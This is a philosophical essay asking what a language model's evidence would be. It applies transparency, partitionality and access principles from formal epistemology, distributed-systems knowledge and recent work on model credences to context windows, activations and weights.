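# What counts as a neural network's evidence when evidence-transparency principles are applied to it

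## What do transparency and partitionality require?

Formal epistemology uses logic and probability theory to study belief and evidence. It represents an agent's opinions as credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and works out how new evidence should change them. Much of the standard theory assumes that evidence is transparent and partitional. Transparency is the principle that whenever a proposition is an agent's total evidence, that proposition entails that it is the agent's total evidence. Partitionality is the condition that, in every possibility, exactly one of the propositions that could be the agent's total evidence is true. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human beings meet either condition. The question is harder to pose for a neural network, because nobody has settled which of its inputs or internal states would be its evidence.

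Philosophers do not agree on what evidence is for people either. Bertrand Russell took it to be sense data, the immediate items of present experience, and W. V. Quine took it to be the stimulation of the sensory receptors. More recent accounts identify it with everything a person knows, or with her current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), which collects these proposals, suggests that philosophers disagree because they expect evidence to play several roles, and perhaps no single thing can play them all. The relevant role here is in a theory of updating, where evidence is what an agent's later credences should depend on. Transparency and partitionality concern only the structure of evidence, so one can state them before deciding what it consists of.

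### Situations, propositions and the evidence function

The formal picture starts from a set of possible situations, each specific enough to settle every question at issue. Suppose someone has put a ball under one of three cups. If the only question is where the ball is, there are three situations, 1, 2 and 3, one for each cup. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so "the ball is not under cup 1" is the set {2, 3}. A proposition p entails q when every situation in p is also in q.

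An evidence function E maps each situation w to E(w), the set of situations that the agent's total evidence in w leaves open. An agent who lifts cup 1 and finds nothing there has total evidence {2, 3}. Her evidence in w entails p when p is true in every situation in E(w), so E(w) is the strongest proposition her evidence entails.

Philosophers differ on what goes into E. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, counts a proposition as evidence when it has become rational for the agent to be certain of it. Timothy Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, equates an agent's total evidence with the total content of what she knows. Both treat evidence as factive, meaning that all evidence is true. Factivity requires w to belong to E(w), so the actual situation is always among the open ones.

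Conditionalization is the standard rule for using evidence. The agent plans to respond to each body of evidence e she might receive by moving from her present credences C to her credences conditional on e, where C(p | e) = C(p and e) / C(e). If she starts with credence 1/3 in each cup and learns {2, 3}, she moves to 0 for cup 1 and 1/2 for each of the others. The rule does not require her to recognize which e she has received.

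If we treat propositions as sets of situations, two sentences that are true in the same situations express the same proposition. An agent who has one logical truth as evidence therefore has them all, however hard they are to prove. Williamson accepts this as a harmless idealization for his purposes. If even a logically perfect agent can have badly misleading evidence about her own epistemic position, being worse at logic will not protect other agents from the problem.

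### Why the conditions stand or fall together

Besides transparency, three principles connect an agent's evidence with facts about that evidence. Each amounts to a requirement on every situation v that E(w) leaves open.

| Principle | In words | Requirement when E(w) leaves v open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | If e is the total evidence, the evidence entails that e is the total evidence | E(v) is the same set as E(w) |
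| Positive access | If the evidence entails p, it entails that it entails p | E(v) lies inside E(w) |
| Negative access | If the evidence does not entail p, it entails that it does not | E(w) lies inside E(v) |
| Brouwer principle | Any evidence the agent might have, for all her evidence entails, is true | E(v) leaves w open |

Logicians call positive access the S4 principle, negative access S5, and the Brouwer principle B. Gallow lists four claims that are equivalent if evidence is factive: transparency, negative access, positive access combined with the Brouwer principle, and partitionality.

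Transparency and factivity together imply that the possible bodies of evidence form a partition. If two possible bodies of evidence, e and f, share a situation v, then an agent whose evidence is e cannot rule out v, so by transparency e must be the total evidence in v. By the same argument, f must be the total evidence in v. An agent has only one total body of evidence in any situation, so e and f are the same. Distinct bodies of evidence therefore never overlap. By factivity, every situation belongs to the body of evidence the agent has in it, so together the bodies of evidence cover all the possibilities.

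Partitionality in turn implies negative access. Suppose E(w) leaves v open. Then v belongs to E(w) and, by factivity, to E(v). The two sets overlap, so in a partition they are identical. Therefore, if the evidence in w does not entail p, neither does the evidence in any situation that E(w) leaves open, which means the evidence in w entails that the evidence does not entail p.

Conversely, to derive transparency from negative access, suppose again that E(w) leaves v open. By negative access, E(w) is a subset of E(v). By factivity, w is in E(w), so it is also in E(v), which means E(v) leaves w open. Applying negative access again, this time from v, shows that E(v) is a subset of E(w). The two sets are therefore equal, as transparency requires.

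Positive access and the Brouwer principle together also give this result. If v is open in w, positive access implies that E(v) is contained in E(w). The Brouwer principle implies that w is open in v, so by positive access E(w) is also contained in E(v), and the two are equal. Conversely, if the evidence is the same in every open situation, both principles hold.

A single overlap between two different bodies of evidence is enough to refute transparency, and any counterexample must violate positive access or the Brouwer principle (or both). Gallow's smallest example has four situations. In situations 1 and 2 the total evidence is e = {1, 2, 3}; in situations 3 and 4 it is f = {2, 3, 4}. Although e and f overlap, the proposition *that e is the total evidence*, {1, 2}, does not overlap with the proposition *that f is the total evidence*, {3, 4}. Propositions of the form "x is the total evidence"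 always form a partition, even when the bodies of evidence don't, because exactly one of them is true in each situation. With equal credence in the four situations, an agent who conditionalizes on e gives situation 3 a credence of 1/3, while an agent who conditionalizes on the proposition that e is her total evidence gives it 0. If transparency held, both procedures would give the same credences.

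### The unmarked clock

Williamson's clock is the standard case against positive access. An observer looks from some distance at a round dial with one hand and no markings. The hand's possible positions are so close together that she can locate it only to within one position. If we number the positions in order around the dial, her evidence is {2, 3, 4} when the hand is at 3 and {3, 4, 5} when it is at 4.

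These sets overlap without being identical, so partitionality fails. Positive access also fails. Let p be the proposition that the hand is in {2, 3, 4}. When the hand is at 3, the evidence entails p but leaves open that the hand is at 4, where the evidence would be {3, 4, 5} and would not entail p. So the evidence at 3 entails p without entailing that the evidence entails p. Negative access fails at 3 too, because the evidence there does not entail that the hand is in {3, 4, 5} but leaves open that the hand is at 4, where the evidence would entail it. The Brouwer principle still holds, because whenever one position is open from another, the reverse is also true.

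Each position of the hand gives the observer different evidence. If she knew how the set-up worked and could tell exactly what her evidence was, she could deduce exactly where the hand was pointing, but her eyesight is not good enough for her to know that.

Williamson's main concern is how improbable it can be, on an observer's evidence, that she has that evidence. At position 3 the observer's evidence is {2, 3, 4}, and she would have that evidence at no other position. If every position has the same initial probability, the probability on her evidence that she has it is therefore 1/3. With a margin of error of h positions on each side, the probability is 1/(2h + 1), so a margin of 50 positions gives 1/101. A real observer would also be unsure of her margin, but Williamson argues that the probability still gets no higher than one half, as long as the margin is as likely to be smaller than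 its true value as larger.

Gallow restates the case as three jointly inconsistent claims, which makes it easier to see where a defender of positive access has to object.

1. The strongest thing the observer learns is that the hand lies in some interval from a to b, endpoints included, with a before b.
2. Her evidence entails that if the hand is at b, then her evidence does not entail that it is no further than b.
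3. Positive access holds.

By claim 1, her evidence entails that the hand is no further than b. By claim 3, her evidence also entails that it entails this. It then follows from the contrapositive of claim 2 that her evidence entails that the hand is not at b. But the interval in claim 1 includes b, so she cannot have learned that. Williamson gives up positive access (claim 3). Gallow reports that others reject claim 2.

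### The red wall

A different kind of case counts against the Brouwer principle but not against positive access. In the good case, an observer looks at a red wall in ordinary white light, and her evidence entails that the wall is red. In the bad case, she looks at a white wall under red light. The wall looks the same to her, and her evidence does not rule out that she is in the good case.

The evidence function is E(good) = {good} and E(bad) = {good, bad}. The first set is contained in the second, so the two bodies of evidence again overlap. In the bad case, the observer's evidence leaves open that she is in the good case, where her evidence entails that the wall is red. The wall is not red in the bad case, so the Brouwer principle fails. Negative access also fails there, because she lacks the evidence that the wall is red but her evidence does not entail that she lacks it. Positive access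 holds in both cases.

The asymmetry is deliberate and reflects an anti-sceptical view on which a person who sees her hands has evidence that she has hands, even though a brain in a vat with the same experiences would lack that evidence and could not notice the lack. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, reports a more general argument against negative access by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Rational agents can be wrong about almost any subject, and only truths can be evidence. A rational agent can therefore believe a falsehood of the sort that might have been evidence, and fail to realize that it is not evidence. If negative access were true, her evidence would entail that the falsehood is not part of her evidence, so her honest mistake would be a failure of rationality.

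### Internalist replies

Internalists accept transparency, while externalists hold that evidence can fail to entail what it is. Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, points out that epistemologists also call a view internalist when it makes justification depend on factors within the thinker. This is a different sense of the word, because transparency is a matter of access, and a factor can be within a thinker without being accessible to her.

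An internalist's easiest reply is that the externalist has left out some evidence. Gallow considers a version of the three cups case in which the agent may peek under one cup, though she can't tell in advance which, or may fail to peek at all. She could apparently learn just "not 1" or just "not 2", and these overlap because both are true if the ball is under cup 3. But if she learns "not 1" and responds rationally, she also becomes certain of it. If she has evidence of that change, her total evidence is stronger than "not 1" and rules out the situations in which she became certain of "not 2" instead. Once evidence about her own changes of credence is included, the propositions she might learn form a partition again. Internalists and externalists dispute how often real agents have such evidence, and Gallow expects externalists to draw their counterexamples from messier cases than this one.

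For the red wall, the internalist denies that the good case yields the evidence that the wall is red. In both cases the observer learns only that the wall appears red, so the evidence is the same. But if looking at a red wall in good light never gives conclusive evidence of its colour, scepticism about the external world may follow. Salow, who defends the internalist reply, admits that he cannot say how to prevent this.

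Salow takes a more constructive reply to the clock from Robert Stalnaker, who would distinguish situations by both the hand's position and the observer's best guess about it. Suppose her guess is never off by more than one position. When she guesses 3, her evidence leaves open three situations, with the hand at 2, 3 or 4 and the guess at 3 in each. When she guesses 4, it leaves open the hand at 3, 4 or 5, with the guess at 4 in each. No situation appears in both sets, because the guesses differ. Claim 2 in Gallow's list is then false, because the hand can be at the edge of the range compatible with her guess.

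The same construction works for any feature of the agent. Her evidence in w leaves open exactly those situations in which the feature has the value it has in w. The result is always a partition, and transparency holds automatically. The difficulty lies in choosing the feature, because the construction describes an agent's evidence only if she can exploit every difference in that feature. Salow does not prove that people can do this with their guesses, and he calls the proposal a promissory note. He observes that guesses take discrete values and may be easier to use in reasoning than the fine detail of a visual impression.

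Williamson doubts that this can be done. His later paper *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* considers theories, including Stalnaker's and Daniel Greco's, on which the observer's internal state carries information about the clock and trivially carries information about itself. The dial looks the same from every angle, so a theory should treat its positions alike. Williamson shows that, across situations that differ only by a rotation of the whole set-up, on such a theory the observer must be either in the same internal state for every position of the hand or in a different state for each. If the state is always the same, she learns nothing by looking. If it differs for every position, however close the positions are, she has information about exactly which state she is in. Even if her brain held a perfect image of the dial, which would carry exact information about the hand, she would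 still have to read the image.

That objection seems right. Being in a state is different from being able to tell which state one is in, and a theory that treats them as the same assumes transparency instead of explaining it. Some agents may still meet the standard, but anyone who claims that a given agent does has to show it.

Salow's stronger argument for internalism is that externalism would make wishful thinking respectable. He imagines that he wants to believe he is popular, whether or not he is, so he asks a friend who knows the answer to set the clock. The friend sets it to 3 if Salow is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 2 and 4. Suppose Salow's initial credence that he is popular is 1/2. If the hand is at 3, his evidence leaves all three positions open and his credence stays at 1/2. If the hand is at 2 or 4, his evidence rules out only the other of those two positions,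 and conditionalization raises his credence to 2/3. His confidence can therefore rise but not fall, and it rises only when he is unpopular.

One might object that the subject would not notice the extra evidence and so need not respond to it. To meet this objection, Salow builds a version in which the gain is certain. If the subject is popular, his friend shows him a red wall and plays him a genuine bird call. If not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with an imitation (a white wall under red light or a bird flute). On the externalist's account, the all-genuine set-up gives conclusive evidence of popularity. Each mixed set-up gives evidence that rules out only the other mixed one, which again raises his credence that he is popular from 1/2 to 2/3. So he knows beforehand that his evidence will favour his popularity whether or not he is popular, and this is plainly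 no way to find anything out.

Under some idealizing assumptions (no loss of information, no doubt about what supports what, finitely many possible bodies of evidence), Salow shows that an agent can bias her own inquiry in this open-eyed way only if access fails, and that any failure of access can be used to do so. He concludes that this is a powerful reason to accept transparency. But the argument also relies on conditionalization, and Gallow gives up that rule rather than externalism. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow himself holds that internalism about access is false, but that its counterexamples are "elusive" in a way that keeps rational agents from suspecting that they are counterexamples themselves.

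Both sides can agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about which feature of an agent determines her evidence and how finely she can discriminate that feature. For a language model, engineers can at least list the candidate features.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The context window is the sequence of tokens the model can process at one time. It holds the user's messages, the developer's instructions, any documents a search tool has fetched, and the text the model has produced so far.

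The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes scores for each position and the ones before it, and mixes in information from those positions in proportions set by the scores. Another component then transforms each vector separately. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular input are its activations. The network uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the process again.

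How the network computes all this depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers. They start out close to random. During training, the model processes huge quantities of text, and its weights are adjusted a little at a time to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding good answers or completed tasks. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the tokens and the activations.

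One could write a whole neural network as a single function, a very long chain of simple mathematical operations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) argues that such a description would be useless on its own for explaining what a model does in a specific context. It would not identify the model's evidence either, since it would present every quantity in the chain in the same way.

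That leaves four candidates: the text in the context window, the activations, the weights, and the training history that produced the weights. These can easily differ in the information they contain. Suppose a user pastes a long contract into a conversation and asks about clause 14. The context window contains the clause's exact wording. The activations from which the model computes its answer may preserve that wording, only its gist, or nothing useful. The weights encode a good deal about how contracts are usually written, and the training history includes many actual contracts, most of which nobody could reconstruct from the weights.

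## What must something do to count as evidence?

A language model's evidence could be its context window, its activations, its weights or its training history, depending on what evidence is supposed to do. Different philosophers have taken evidence to be what makes certainty rational, what the agent knows, what the agent receives through its senses or some other input channel, or what the agent's beliefs respond to.

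### Four jobs for evidence

In a parable of Gallow's, different things do these jobs. An agent stands in a windowless room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button sets her credences, which appear on a display outside the room. Her hands shake, so she sometimes hits a neighbouring button, and she never finds out when she has.

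Suppose the screen shows 2 and she presses button 2. Her input channel has delivered the number 2, but her credences depend on which button she presses, and they would have been the same if the screen had shown 1 or 3 and her hand had slipped to button 2. So pressing button 2 should not make her certain that the screen shows 2. She can safely rule out only 4, the number opposite 2 on the circle. The answer is much the same if evidence is what she knows, as Williamson holds, because a belief that the screen shows 2 could too easily have been false to count as knowledge.

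| Job of evidence | Evidence when the screen shows 2 and she presses 2 | Do the possible bodies of evidence form a partition? |
|---|---|---|
| What the input channel delivers | The screen shows 2 | Yes |
| What her credences respond to | She pressed button 2 | Yes |
| What makes certainty rational | The screen does not show 4 | No |
| What she knows | At most, that the screen does not show 4 | No |

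Gallow calls what experience teaches "experiential evidence" and what it has become rational to be certain of "certainty evidence". In the parable, only the experiential evidence forms a partition. The reverse can also happen. Suppose experience teaches an agent either {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3, 4}, as in his example of the four situations, and she is sure to respond correctly to whichever it is. She can then plan to become certain of which one experience taught her, so her certainty evidence forms a partition although her experiential evidence does not.

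We have to decide what role evidence plays before we can say whether an agent's evidence is partitional. For a theory of updating, the most useful way to define evidence is as what the agent's beliefs respond to, because an agent's credences cannot vary with a difference that has no effect on them.

### A test for the evidence role

Isaacs and Russell (2022) make this role precise in *Updating Without Evidence*. They start from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's 2006 argument for conditionalization, which takes a partition of the situations as given. The agent can adopt only plans that prescribe the same credences throughout each cell of the partition, and she is certain to carry out whichever plan she adopts. Among these plans, conditionalizing on the true cell has the highest expected accuracy, where accuracy means closeness to the truth. The partition therefore plays the role of evidence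 in two ways. It determines what her later credences can depend on, and the best plan makes her certain of the true cell.

Isaacs and Russell drop the assumption that plans always succeed. Their agent can plan anything, even to believe all and only truths, but she may fail to carry out her plan. In their simplest models, which they call guess models, she in effect guesses which situation she is in and adopts the credences her plan prescribes for that situation. Let P(s) be her prior credence in situation s, and c(s, t) the probability that she guesses t when she is in s. The best credences to plan for a guess of t are her priors conditional on her guessing t, which give each situation s a credence proportional to P(s) × c(s, t).

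Now compare this with conditionalizing on the cell that contains t. That gives credence 0 to every situation outside the cell and keeps the situations inside it in proportion to P(s). The two agree for every t if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Perfect sensitivity.** The guess is certain to be in the same cell as the actual situation, so c(s, t) = 0 whenever s and t are in different cells.
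- **Perfect insensitivity to anything else.** Within a cell, the situation makes no difference to the guess, so c(s, t) = c(s′, t) whenever s, s′ and t are in the same cell.

In their easy example, a parent wonders whether her daughter will be cranky in the evening, and learns only whether the child has napped. The parent guesses "nap, not cranky" if the daughter naps and "no nap, cranky" if she doesn't. The partition into nap and no nap meets both conditions, so the parent should conditionalize on the nap.

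Small changes to the example show what each condition contributes. Suppose the daughter naps on half of all days and is in a good mood after 80% of her naps. If the parent misremembers whether there was a nap 5% of the time, both on days with a nap and on days without one, sensitivity fails. When the parent guesses that there was a nap, her credence in it should be 0.95 instead of 1. Suppose instead that the parent is always right about the nap, but her guess about the mood is slightly informative. If she guesses "not cranky" on nap days with probability 0.9 when the child will be in a good mood and 0.6 when she won't, insensitivity fails. A guess of "not cranky" should then raise the parent's credence in a good mood to about 0.86, while conditionalizing on the nap alone would leave it at 0.8.

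No partition satisfies both sensitivity and insensitivity for the unmarked clock. The observer may mistake any position for its neighbour, so sensitivity requires neighbouring positions to be in the same cell, which puts every position on the dial in one cell. Insensitivity then requires each guess to be just as likely at one position as at any other, but she never mistakes 12 for 6.

If the situation fully determines the guess, at most one partition can pass. Two situations must share a cell exactly when they lead to the same guess, so each cell is the set of all situations that produce a given guess. Any finer partition fails because it separates situations in which the agent has the same credences.

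### Evidence as an output

Gallow starts with the propositions an agent might receive as evidence and works out how she should respond to them. Isaacs and Russell instead start by describing how an agent's credences depend on the world, ask which plan would be most accurate, and only then look for anything that plays the role of evidence. When evidence appears in their analysis, it is "not as an input, but as an output". For the clock, with suitable error rates, the best plan is still to conditionalize on the overlapping three-position sets, so something like evidence emerges even though the sets do not form a partition. In other cases, the best plan does not conditionalize on anything.

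The best plan treats "my guess is t" as if the agent had learned it, so one could object that she still has evidence, namely her guess. Isaacs and Russell reply that the situations in their models don't specify the agent's guess, so the models cannot require her to be certain of it. The guess also need not be psychologically real, since it can be just a device for calculating how her credences might turn out. They compare the project to working out how to assemble a robot from imperfect parts so that it forms the most accurate beliefs.

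This suits a neural network, whose developers cannot stipulate what its evidence is but can measure how its outputs vary with its inputs. Guess models are less obviously suitable, because they assume that the agent's pattern of errors is the same whichever plan she tries to follow. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, asks why every available plan should involve the same guess, and points out that conditionalizing does not seem to involve guessing a situation. The assumption probably fails for a network. Training shapes both its responses and the distinctions its activations preserve, so the same network trained towards a different response would probably make different mistakes. Isaacs and Russell allow for this in more general models without guesses, but they have no equally simple test for the evidence role in those models.

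### Why the same internal state gives a partition

For networks, the most useful fact about partitionality is elementary. Let N(w) be the internal state a system is in when the situation is w. Say that two situations match if they produce the same state, so that v matches w when N(v) = N(w). Matching is an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties:

1. Every situation matches itself, since N(w) = N(w).
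2. If v matches w, then w matches v.
3. If u matches v and v matches w, then u matches w, since N(u) = N(v) = N(w).

Now let the evidence in w leave open exactly the situations that match w, so that E(w) = {v : N(v) = N(w)}. By property 1, w belongs to E(w), so the evidence is factive and the possible bodies of evidence cover every situation. Suppose two of them, E(w) and E(v), share a situation u. Then N(w) = N(u) = N(v), so E(w) = E(v). The bodies of evidence therefore partition the situations, and transparency, positive access and negative access follow.

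The proof assumes only that N is a function, with exactly one state for each situation. N could preserve every detail of the input or almost none, and the state could be a list of billions of activations or a single bit.

Randomness can seem to violate this. Suppose situation 1 can produce state *a* or *b*, situation 2 can produce *b* or *c*, and situation 3 can produce *c* or *d*. Situations 1 and 2 can produce the same state, and so can 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 cannot. So "can produce the same state" is not an equivalence relation, and evidence defined by it overlaps as it does for the clock. Describing the situations more finely, so that each specifies the outcomes of any random draws, makes N a function again. A language model picks its output tokens at random, and the text it has already produced records the picks. Replacing "the same state" with "a similar state" also breaks the proof,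 because a chain of small differences can add up to a large one.

Stalnaker applied this construction to the observer's guess about the clock. Williamson objected that an agent still has to read the state she is in. His objection applies here too, because the proof doesn't require the system to do anything with its state.

### Knowledge defined by local states

Computer scientists have used the same construction since the 1980s to reason about distributed systems, in which processors work together by exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, note that designers naturally talk about what a processor knows. For example, once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" that a packet of data has arrived and can safely discard its copy.

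To make such talk exact, they describe a system by the set of all its possible runs, where a run is a complete history of the system. At each moment of a run, a processor has a "view", which could be its current internal state or the whole history of what it has observed. The processor knows a fact at a given moment if the fact holds at every moment of every possible run where the processor has that same view. Since having the same view is an equivalence relation, this kind of knowledge satisfies both positive and negative access. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* credits Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi with developing the idea into a framework called interpreted systems, in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). In this framework, an agent's "local state" contains all the information about the system that the agent can access.

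*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) calls a process's local state "ample evidence" for a fact if the fact holds whenever the process is in that state. In the terms used here, the state's evidence is E(w), and the process knows whatever E(w) entails.

The definition does not settle what belongs in the local state. Halpern and Moses consider several options, including the complete history, the contents of memory and the processor's place in its program. The choice affects what the processor knows. If the local state is the complete history, the processor never forgets. If it records only the processor's current state, two different histories can lead to the same state, and the processor no longer knows which occurred. Even if the local state never changes, the processor knows every fact that holds throughout the system. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*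 (2016) suggests as a rule of thumb that the local state should consist of the local information the agent may use in deciding what to do. This is close to the evidence role, but information that an agent may use does not always affect its credences.

A system can have this kind of knowledge without representing it anywhere. Suppose a processor's register always holds the product of two large prime numbers. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the factors are the same whenever the register holds it. By the definition, the processor knows the factors, though it may have no practical way of computing them. Halpern and Moses accept that a processor can have such knowledge without being "aware" of it or computing it. They also mention a stricter alternative, on which a processor knows a fact only if it appears explicitly in a designated part of the processor's storage.

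Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call the state-based notion of knowledge "external". It is a tool for designers. A process cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense, because the definition refers to every possible run of the system. A designer can survey those runs, but the process's state need not contain any description of them.

The same is true of a neural network. If its activations differ whenever clause 14 of the user's contract differs, an observer who knew exactly how the network responds to every input could recover the clause from those activations. But the network may still be unable to quote the clause, and the wording may not affect its answer. The same-state construction identifies the information a state carries, and the evidence-role test also requires the agent's credences to respond to that information.

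### Does overlapping evidence imply imperfect sensitivity?

If the same-state construction always gives a partition, we need to explain how bodies of evidence could ever overlap. Schwarz argues in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality* that they can overlap only for an agent whose beliefs are not perfectly sensitive to her evidence.

He begins with the usual examples. On the externalist's account, the clock observer's evidence depends on the hand's exact position, but her beliefs don't reliably depend on it. She could easily respond as if her evidence were {1, 2, 3} when it is {2, 3, 4}. In the red wall example, an observer who believes what her evidence entails in the good case will presumably believe the same thing in the bad case, where her evidence no longer supports it.

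Schwarz credits the first of his more general arguments to Gallow. An agent whose beliefs were perfectly sensitive to her evidence could adopt any plan that assigns credences to bodies of evidence. One such plan is auto-epistemic conditionalization, in which she conditionalizes on the proposition that E is her total evidence instead of on E. In the clock example, that plan would make her certain of the hand's exact position, and so more accurate than ordinary conditionalization would. But by stipulation, she can't tell exactly where the hand is. If she could carry out the plan, the proposition that E is her total evidence would also seem to play the evidence role better than E does, and propositions of that form always make a partition.

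Another argument starts from two propositions, A and B, that can both be true. Suppose an agent's beliefs respond perfectly to whether A is true and to whether B is true, with a different response to each. When both are true, she cannot give both responses, so her beliefs must depend on which combination holds: both true, only A, only B, or neither. These combinations form a partition, and there is a good case for calling the true one her evidence.

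Schwarz does not regard the case as conclusive, and lists several replies:

- The agent might always proportion her beliefs to her evidence but not know what she believes. In the bad case she would be unsure of the wall's colour without realizing that she was unsure, so she could not work out that she was in the bad case.
- Nilanjan Das argues that auto-epistemic conditionalization conflicts with plausible connections between evidence and belief, and concludes that expected accuracy is the wrong way to choose an updating rule.
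- Aaron Bronfman suggests that an agent who does not know what her total evidence is cannot adopt a rule that tells her to conditionalize on it.
- Evidence might have a different job. If it is what the senses tell the agent, one can simply stipulate that hers do not tell her the exact position of the hand.

Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, also finds that the usual accuracy argument relies on assumptions that externalists reject. She still argues that externalists must accept either that conditionalization is not the rational way to update or that the rational way to update does not maximize expected accuracy.

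The first reply is somewhat plausible for neural networks, which could easily compute the right credences without representing what those credences are. But it would be a strange way to design a system. If the system's credences reliably differ when the hand is at 3 and when it is at 4, a designer could in principle have made it certain of the hand's position in each case. Overlapping evidence would then waste information the system was already using. The last reply seems stronger, because it gives up the claim that evidence is whatever beliefs respond to. So a network's evidence can overlap if it consists of what the network knows or the information in its input, and the network responds to that imperfectly. If its evidence is instead whatever fixes its credences, that evidence is partitional.

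### Does a language model have beliefs or credences?

All of this assumes that the system has credences, or at least something that plays a similar role. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, warn that carrying information is not enough for having credences. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow does not know anything. The local-state definition implies that it does. Representing the world is not enough either. A person who imagines being a chef represents something false without making a mistake, whereas a false belief is defective.

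Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model that has only learned to predict text fails this standard, even if it contains an elaborate model of the world. Training selects its internal states for how well they help to predict text, so a false representation that helps still fulfills its function. Fine-tuning can change this. If raters reward truthful answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings, its states can acquire the function of being true. Input from a camera or another perceptual source could have the same effect, as could training on text that developers select for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the connection between ratings and truth may be too loose.

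They also propose a way to measure a model's credence in a proposition p. Ask the model whether p is the case, and add up the probabilities it assigns to all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure". Do the same for all the ways of dissenting. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If assent has probability 0.6, dissent 0.2 and everything else 0.2, the credence is 0.75. Credences calculated this way need not obey the laws of probability. A model could have a credence above one half in both p and its negation. That would make the model incoherent, but it would not show that the model lacked credences.

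Hofweber and colleagues do not apply rules of updating to current models, because they find it unclear what a model's evidence would be. People, they say, get evidence from perception or from what others communicate. They consider fine-tuning and direct editing, which can change a model's beliefs, but treat both as outside interventions rather than rational responses by the model.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical. They think it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, and it does better than chance. This suggests that the activations contain information about truth, but Keeling and Street note that it doesn't show that the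 state carrying the information is a belief, let alone a credence.

They also doubt the usual ways of measuring credences. A model's stated confidence depends partly on chance, since the software picks each token at random. Asking the question repeatedly averages out the randomness, but the frequencies still depend on settings the user chooses. The formula from Hofweber and colleagues has the same form as a principle that Keeling and Street reject. Both ignore answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the proposition without plainly affirming or denying it. Hofweber and colleagues would set aside "I am quite sure that p" as partly a comment on the model's own state, but this doesn't help much with "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

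Some of these problems matter less for identifying evidence than for measuring credences. One example is temperature, a setting that divides the model's token scores before the software converts them into probabilities. If "yes" scores one point more than "no" and only those two words are counted, the credence is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. But two situations that give the same credence at one temperature give the same credence at every other, so the partition does not change. The wording of the question is a more serious problem, because two wordings could group the situations differently.

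Later work mostly treats belief as a way of predicting behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that models' reported credences violate basic axioms of probability. It also cites Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal that belief attributions should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use instead of relying on a single verbal report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a single underlying belief state could account for a model's different outputs, and concludes that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. Its tests cover only one-off decisions, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models have beliefs.

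Such a thin notion is probably enough for the evidence-role test, which needs only credence-like quantities that vary with the situation. It is not enough for accounts on which evidence is what the system knows or can rationally be certain of. It also raises a practical problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which likewise attributes beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, finds that a language model's beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals and change easily with context. We would expect some of that change from a system responding to evidence. But models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and a model that starts playing a role has not necessarily updated on anything.

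## Is the text in the context window the evidence?

The context window is the obvious candidate for a language model's evidence, because information about the current situation enters there as text from users, developers and search tools, much as light reaches an observer's retina. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so if a model answers two users differently, the difference must come from the text or from the random choice of tokens. The text is also exact, because the network receives a definite sequence of tokens. A sequence containing "3" is different from one containing "4", whereas the observer of the unmarked clock cannot distinguish a hand at 3 from a hand at 4.

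Different sequences also exclude one another, because the entire contents of a context window at a given moment are a single string. So whenever the model is processing text, exactly one proposition of the form "the whole context is this string" is true, and these propositions form a partition. This is the same-state construction again, with the string as the state, so transparency holds if a model's total evidence is that a particular string occurred.

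But people who speak of the evidence in a model's context usually mean what the text says, and that behaves differently.

### Strings, reports and contents

Suppose a search tool adds the sentence "The museum closes on 4/5" to the window. The model might have learned any of three propositions:

1. This string occurred in the context.
2. The text says that the museum closes on 4 May.
3. The museum closes on 4 May.

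Only the first is sure to be true. The second is false if the writer was American, because they would have meant 5 April. Even if the writer meant 4 May, the third may be false because the page may be out of date.

Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019), in *Uncertainty About Evidence*, develop a logic for agents in this position. They imagine someone who reads 11.1 on a measuring device without knowing its margin of error, or even what it measures. She is certain of the reading but not of what it rules out. In their models, the interpretation of a piece of evidence in a given situation is the set of situations it leaves open there, and the agent knows only what follows from every interpretation. Positive access can then fail for what the evidence entails, even when she is certain which piece of evidence she has, as in their version of Williamson's clock.

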